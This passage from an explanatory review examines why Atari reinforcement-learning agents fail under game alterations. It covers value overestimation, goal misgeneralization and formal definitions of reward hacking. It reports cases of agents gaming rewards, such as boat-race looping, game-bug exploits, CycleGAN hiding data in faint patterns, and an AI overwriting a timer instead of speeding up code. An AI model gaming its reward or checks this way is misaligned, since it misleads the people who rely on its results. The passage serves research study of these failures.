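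| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

DQN was more fragile than PPO in some games but not in others. Shifting the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel reduced DQN's score by about two thirds and did not reduce PPO's, but in Star Gunner only DQN took advantage of the easier targets. Both failed completely in Boxing when the player's boxer changed colour.

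Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The table suggests at least two problems. In Boxing, the rules and the opponent's behaviour are unchanged, so the agents probably failed because their networks no longer recognized the boxer. None of the six object-based versions of PPO lost more than 14 points to the change of colour, which supports this explanation. In Freeway, the cars look the same but no longer move, so the agents must have learned something about crossing that works only in moving traffic.

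Object-based agents did not solve the second problem, since most of them also scored much lower when an alteration changed how the game plays. Decision-tree agents of the kind Delfosse and colleagues had developed were the most robust, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

In Seaquest, too, an agent's skill depended on familiar surroundings. A C51 agent, which is value-based, scored about 123,600 points, far more than it could have earned without repeatedly surfacing with divers, so it could evidently rescue them. With all enemies removed, it scored nothing, even though rescuing divers still earned points and people's scores rose in the same version.

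It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues suggest its network design in one place and its method of collecting experience and updating its policy in another. They also contradict themselves about whether their PPO agents used the same type of network as IMPALA. If the PPO agents did, the network cannot explain the difference. Most of the other agents were taken already trained from public collections, so they may also differ in ways unrelated to the learning method. Training IMPALA and PPO with each other's networks would be a cleaner comparison.

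### Rewriting the games

Altering the console's memory can change only what the game stores there. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch in JAX, a Python library that runs numerical code on graphics processors. Researchers can edit the rules of these versions directly. In Kangaroo, for example, they can move the ladders, whose positions are not in the console's memory. *JAXtari* includes the lazy Pong opponent as a ready-made option.

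The new versions also run much faster. A PPO agent that learns from images completes 100 million steps in an average of 32 minutes on one graphics processor.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of these games for ten million steps each, without sticky actions, and then tested them on altered versions. Scores dropped in most cases, including some where the alteration made the game easier. The results extend the earlier findings to more kinds of alteration, but the study included no value-based agents or human players for comparison.

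The researchers warn that some alterations are unfair tests because they change the game's difficulty, its objective or the best way to play. They recommend reporting changes to a game's appearance, rules and rewards separately. They also note that agents generally cannot transfer directly from one simulator to another, because small differences in implementation can make them fail. Since an agent can fail even on a faithful copy of the game it trained on, a drop in performance in any such test does not by itself identify the cue the agent was using.

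Training on varied versions of a game is an obvious remedy, and *JAXtari* makes it easy to try. For Pong, training could vary how the opponent moves between games, so that its paddle no longer reliably indicates where the ball is.

*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) offers some indirect support. In two-player Pong between learning agents, a variant of DQN that explicitly models its opponent did barely better than plain DQN. The researchers inferred that an agent can play well by following the ball alone, whatever its opponent does. A learning opponent moves unpredictably at first and keeps changing, so its paddle is a poorer guide than the computer opponent's. However, the agents shared one network's weights, which the researchers think may have hidden some of the benefit of modelling an opponent. Testing an agent trained this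 way against the lazy opponent would give more direct evidence.

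## Do the agents pursue the score? Competing explanations

A DQN that beats the usual Pong opponent and then loses to one that stands still evidently did not learn to win points in general. Researchers explain such an agent's behaviour in four ways. Some say it pursues the game score, and blame whoever made the score its goal. Others say it pursues the clipped and discounted reward, follows its own Q-values, which may be wrong, or acts from habits that past rewards left behind. These explanations overlap, but they predict different behaviour when the game or the training changes.

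### The score

The simplest view is that the agent often optimizes its objective exactly as written, and the fault lies in the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It treats reward hacking as another name for specification gaming, the term that Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the paper, and others used in 2020.

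The remedy depends on where the gap is. Designers have to change what earns points if the reward is flawed, as it may be in Kangaroo, and repair the game if it has a glitch, as Q*bert does. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between these cases is fuzzy, since the reward and the rules of the game together define the task.

A close parallel to Kangaroo comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Agents succeed too rarely to learn from success, so researchers usually train them on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

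The paper collects 26 such anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers and concludes that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Because the anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, they can't show how often such behaviour happens, but they do show that it occurs with more than one way of learning. For example, CycleGAN, an image program trained without reinforcement learning, had to turn aerial photos into maps and then recover the photos from the maps. It hid the details of each photo in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see.

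The collection also includes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. An agent circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. CoastRunners is not an Atari 2600 game, although Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game, so it adds no evidence about agents on the ALE.

An agent that pursued the score would choose whatever earned the most points, even if they came late in the game. This describes the evolved agents fairly well, because their training ranked them by whole-game scores. It doesn't fit a DQN trained with clipped rewards, which has little reason to chase the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man because clipping makes a ghost count no more than a pellet.

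### The training signal

If a DQN learned perfectly, it would maximize the discounted sum of clipped rewards, whatever that did to the score. Van Hasselt and colleagues take this view in their account of clipping. If they are right, raising a prize from 10 points to 1,000 will have no effect on the agent, while changing the discount factor can change its strategy in the same game.

On this view, the researchers' reward clipping, rather than the game's scoring, is to blame for agents neglecting the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

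The training signal is less useful for explaining agents that learn badly. An agent that can't hit the last bricks in Breakout misses out on clipped reward as well as points.

### The agent's own estimates

A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value even if that value is wrong. Its Q-values also tend to be too high, because the "max" in the training target favours overestimates.

Suppose three actions are each truly worth 5, and the network estimates them at 4, 5 and 6. The estimates are right on average, but the target for the previous action uses the highest one, so it includes 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 instead of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95.

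*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that some overestimate is unavoidable when the actions are equally good and the estimates are right on average but not all correct. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

√(C / (m − 1)),

where m is the number of actions and C is the average squared error. In the example, C is 2/3, so the minimum is about 0.58, and the actual overestimate is 1. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average overestimate is (m − 1)/(m + 1). That comes to 0.6 with four actions and 0.89 with all 18 joystick actions.

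Each target builds on a later estimate, so these errors accumulate. If the "max" adds an error of δ at every step, the Q-values end up too high by

γδ / (1 − γ) = 99δ.

An error of 0.1 per step becomes nearly 10, on a scale where the true return of clipped rewards can never exceed 100.

Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose an action and a second set to value it. Suppose the second set's estimates for the same three actions are 5.5, 4.5 and 5. The algorithm picks the third action because its estimate in the first set is 6, but the target uses the second set's value of 5. Double DQN uses DQN's existing target network for the second set.

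The researchers trained DQN and Double DQN and compared each agent's average value estimates with the discounted reward it collected once trained. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores dropped when the overestimates began. Double DQN was much more stable. In five-minute games, its median score was 114.7% of the human tester's, compared with 93.5% for DQN. The two agents differed only in the formula for the target, so a difference in rewards can't explain the improvement.

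Double DQN did not eliminate overestimation. Its two sets of estimates come from a network and an older copy of the same network, so they tend to share errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of Q-values separately. Their agent overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47 of 57 games.

Overestimates do no harm if they raise every action's Q-value equally. DQN played Pong optimally although it slightly overestimated its return. Accurate estimates of danger can also leave an agent's choice of action unchanged. In Seaquest, a network can detect low oxygen and still assign a higher value to shooting than to surfacing.

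Wrong value estimates explain poor play better than they explain exploits. An agent that overrates a useless move will usually try it, earn less than predicted and lower its estimate. But if a bug or loop does earn rewards, those rewards keep confirming its high Q-value, so more accurate estimates would make the agent more likely to keep using it.

### Habits that reward leaves behind

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognize trash and its tendency to pick it up. This does not have to produce an agent that seeks the reward itself. Turner would call an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose reward over completing the task when it could not have both.

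Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal. He also points out that evolution selected people for having descendants without making that their main aim.

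If he is right, an agent should keep behaving the same way when the usual cue no longer leads to the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with PPO agents in CoinRun, a game where the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal.

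Their formal definition compares two explanations of what an agent does in the changed game. The agent may be pursuing some reward function, or it may be following a rule with no goal behind it. If p_agent(τ) and p_device(τ) are the probabilities of a sequence of play τ under these two explanations, a policy misgeneralizes when its reward is low and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average. An agent that simply falls apart in the changed game doesn't qualify.

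In another test, the agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys helped the agents earn reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

More varied training weakens such habits. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

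The Pong agents that depend on the opponent's paddle may be another case of goal misgeneralization, but a low score against the lazy opponent isn't enough to show it. Their play would also have to look purposeful, for instance by keeping their own paddle level with the opponent's. Recording the distance between the two paddles would test for this. Blüml and colleagues interpret their results more broadly as shortcuts, a term that also covers agents that stop functioning.

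### Whether Turner's argument covers Q-learning

In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He writes in the essay that the choice of algorithm might affect whether an agent comes to seek reward. The claim that reward shapes the agent through small updates should still hold for any algorithm that uses reward to calculate those updates, including DQN.

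The essay also discusses value iteration, a close relative of Q-learning that keeps a table of values and spreads each reward back to the situations that lead to it. After enough updates, such an agent must pursue a large enough reward, however distant. Turner answers that this guarantee requires the agent to try everything, which no agent in the real world could do. A plain DQN never learns to fetch the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, which is small-scale evidence for his point.

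Several people disputed Turner's conclusion in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024). One contributor argued that capable agents do optimize reward if they choose the action with the highest estimated sum of future rewards and estimate that sum fairly accurately. The contributor meant agents that plan with a model of the world, which a DQN doesn't have. But a DQN is designed to choose actions this way, and its estimates may be accurate enough on familiar screens. A policy-gradient agent chooses its moves using a network that outputs only probabilities, so Turner's argument fits it more naturally.

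Another contributor described a test with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained with a policy gradient learns to choose the left lever. If someone then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left. A network with a memory, trained the same way but also shown its past rewards, switches levers after a few failures without further training. Even a policy-gradient method can therefore produce an agent that tracks reward.

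An ordinary DQN would fail this test, because it has no record of earlier rewards and its Q-values no longer change. It would do better with training switched back on. Suppose the Q-values start at 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, and each pull moves a lever's Q-value a tenth of the way to the reward received. After 22 unrewarded pulls, the left lever's value is 0.9^22, or about 0.098. A single random pull of the right lever then raises that lever's value to 0.1, and the agent switches. With 5% random moves, the agent randomly pulls the right lever once in 40 pulls on average. A DQN with a large replay memory would take longer to switch, because it would keep training on the old rewards.

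Part of the dispute comes from confusing two processes. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) separates the optimization that changes an agent during training from the optimization the agent does by choosing actions, which is all that remains once training ends. During training, each new reward corrects a DQN's Q-values. After training, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, whether or not those values still predict reward.

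In a DQN, a habit and a wrong estimate can be the same thing. If the network learned to give high Q-values to moves towards the right-hand side, the agent would keep moving right after the prize had moved. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in their CoinRun agent. Its critic, the part that estimates returns, had learned to value a location, while the part that chose the moves had learned to go right. Estimating returns therefore doesn't protect a network from learning the wrong cue. They didn't train a DQN, but in a DQN such a mistake would affect the moves directly, because the agent uses the value estimates to choose them.

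### Definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It is therefore hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

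J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the expected return.

Clipped reward in Ms. Pac-Man easily fails this test if the score is the true reward. We can see this by comparing two ways of playing part of a maze, ignoring discounting.

| Eaten | Clipped reward | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pellets, 4 energy pills and 16 ghosts | 120 | 13,200 |
| 150 pellets | 150 | 1,500 |

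Switching from the first way of playing to the second raises the clipped reward but lowers the score. Under the definition, a proxy reward is hackable if any such pair of policies exists, so the definition classifies rewards and does not show what any agent has learned. The standard for an unhackable proxy is also very demanding. Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy made by leaving terms out of a reward, or by ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, usually does not meet it.

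*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving in one of the paper's examples. It is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_base)

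Applying this to Atari requires choosing a true reward and a base policy. The table below uses a human player as the base policy and assumes that each agent plays close to the best policy for its training reward, which is uncertain for most of them.

| Behaviour | Learner | Hacking if the score is the true reward? | Hacking if progress is the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on the blinking pyramid in Q*bert | Evolution strategy | No, it scores far more than a human | Yes, round two never starts |
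| Punching monkeys in Kangaroo | PPO | Yes, it scores less than a human | Yes, it never reaches the joey |
| Neglecting ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man | Double DQN | Yes, it scores less than a human | Unclear, since eating pellets clears the maze |
| Following the opponent's paddle in Pong | Several, including DQN | No, it wins | No, it wins |

The most famous Atari exploit therefore counts as reward hacking only if the designers wanted something other than points. Even then, it doesn't count if the base policy is random play, which rarely if ever clears a round. An agent that suffocates in Seaquest is reward hacking only if discounting makes fetching a diver a bad choice under the training reward; otherwise, it has failed to learn.

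Turner uses the terms differently in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). He distinguishes finding unintended ways to earn reward, which he calls specification gaming, from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. One commenter doubted that this distinction is natural, citing an AI that was supposed to speed up a program but overwrote the timer instead. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and not part of it. By the same reasoning, the score in the console's memory is an input from which the ALE calculates the reward, so exploiting a bug that inflates the score would be specification gaming, even if the bug works by corrupting the game's memory.

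*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a badly specified reward during training from cheating on a task given in a model's instructions. Only the first can apply to these Atari agents, because they receive no instructions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A modified game could offer the agent two exits. The left exit leads to five prizes of 10 points, one per second, and the right exit leads to a single prize of 1,000 points after ten seconds. The round then ends. With γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions per second, the exits have the following values.

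| Measure | Left exit | Right exit |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 50 | 1,000 |
| Discounted points | 32.5 | 221 |
| Discounted clipped reward | 3.3 | 0.22 |

An agent that pursues the score should go right, while one that pursues its training signal should go left. To check the explanation, researchers could train a second agent without clipping, which should go right. If they then moved the large prize more than about 23 seconds away, discounting alone should make the unclipped agent go left. Both agents would need to try both exits often during training, because otherwise going left might only mean that they had never found the large prize.

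To look for wrong estimates, the researchers would restore the game to the moment of choice many times, force the agent through each exit and let it play on. The average discounted clipped reward from each exit is its actual value for that agent. If the agent prefers the exit with the lower actual value, a wrong Q-value is responsible. To test whether the "max" operator caused the error, the researchers would repeat the training with *Deep Double Q-learning* and the same rewards. If it did, the error should shrink.

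To test for a habit, the researchers would stop the training, swap the prizes behind the two exits and leave them visible on the screen. An agent whose Q-values depend on the prizes should go right, towards the small ones. An agent that learned to value the left side should still go left, and its Q-value for that exit should still be high. If the habit works like the one in CoinRun, swapping the prizes in a few percent of the training rounds should remove it. Better estimates of the usual kind should leave it in place, because the prizes and the side they are on predict the reward equally well until the swap.

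Researchers could build these rounds into a rewritten game, such as one from *JAXtari*, and also use them to train a PPO agent with the same clipping and discount factor as the DQN. If the PPO agent kept going left after the swap while the DQN followed the prizes, Turner would have been right to limit his argument to policy gradients.
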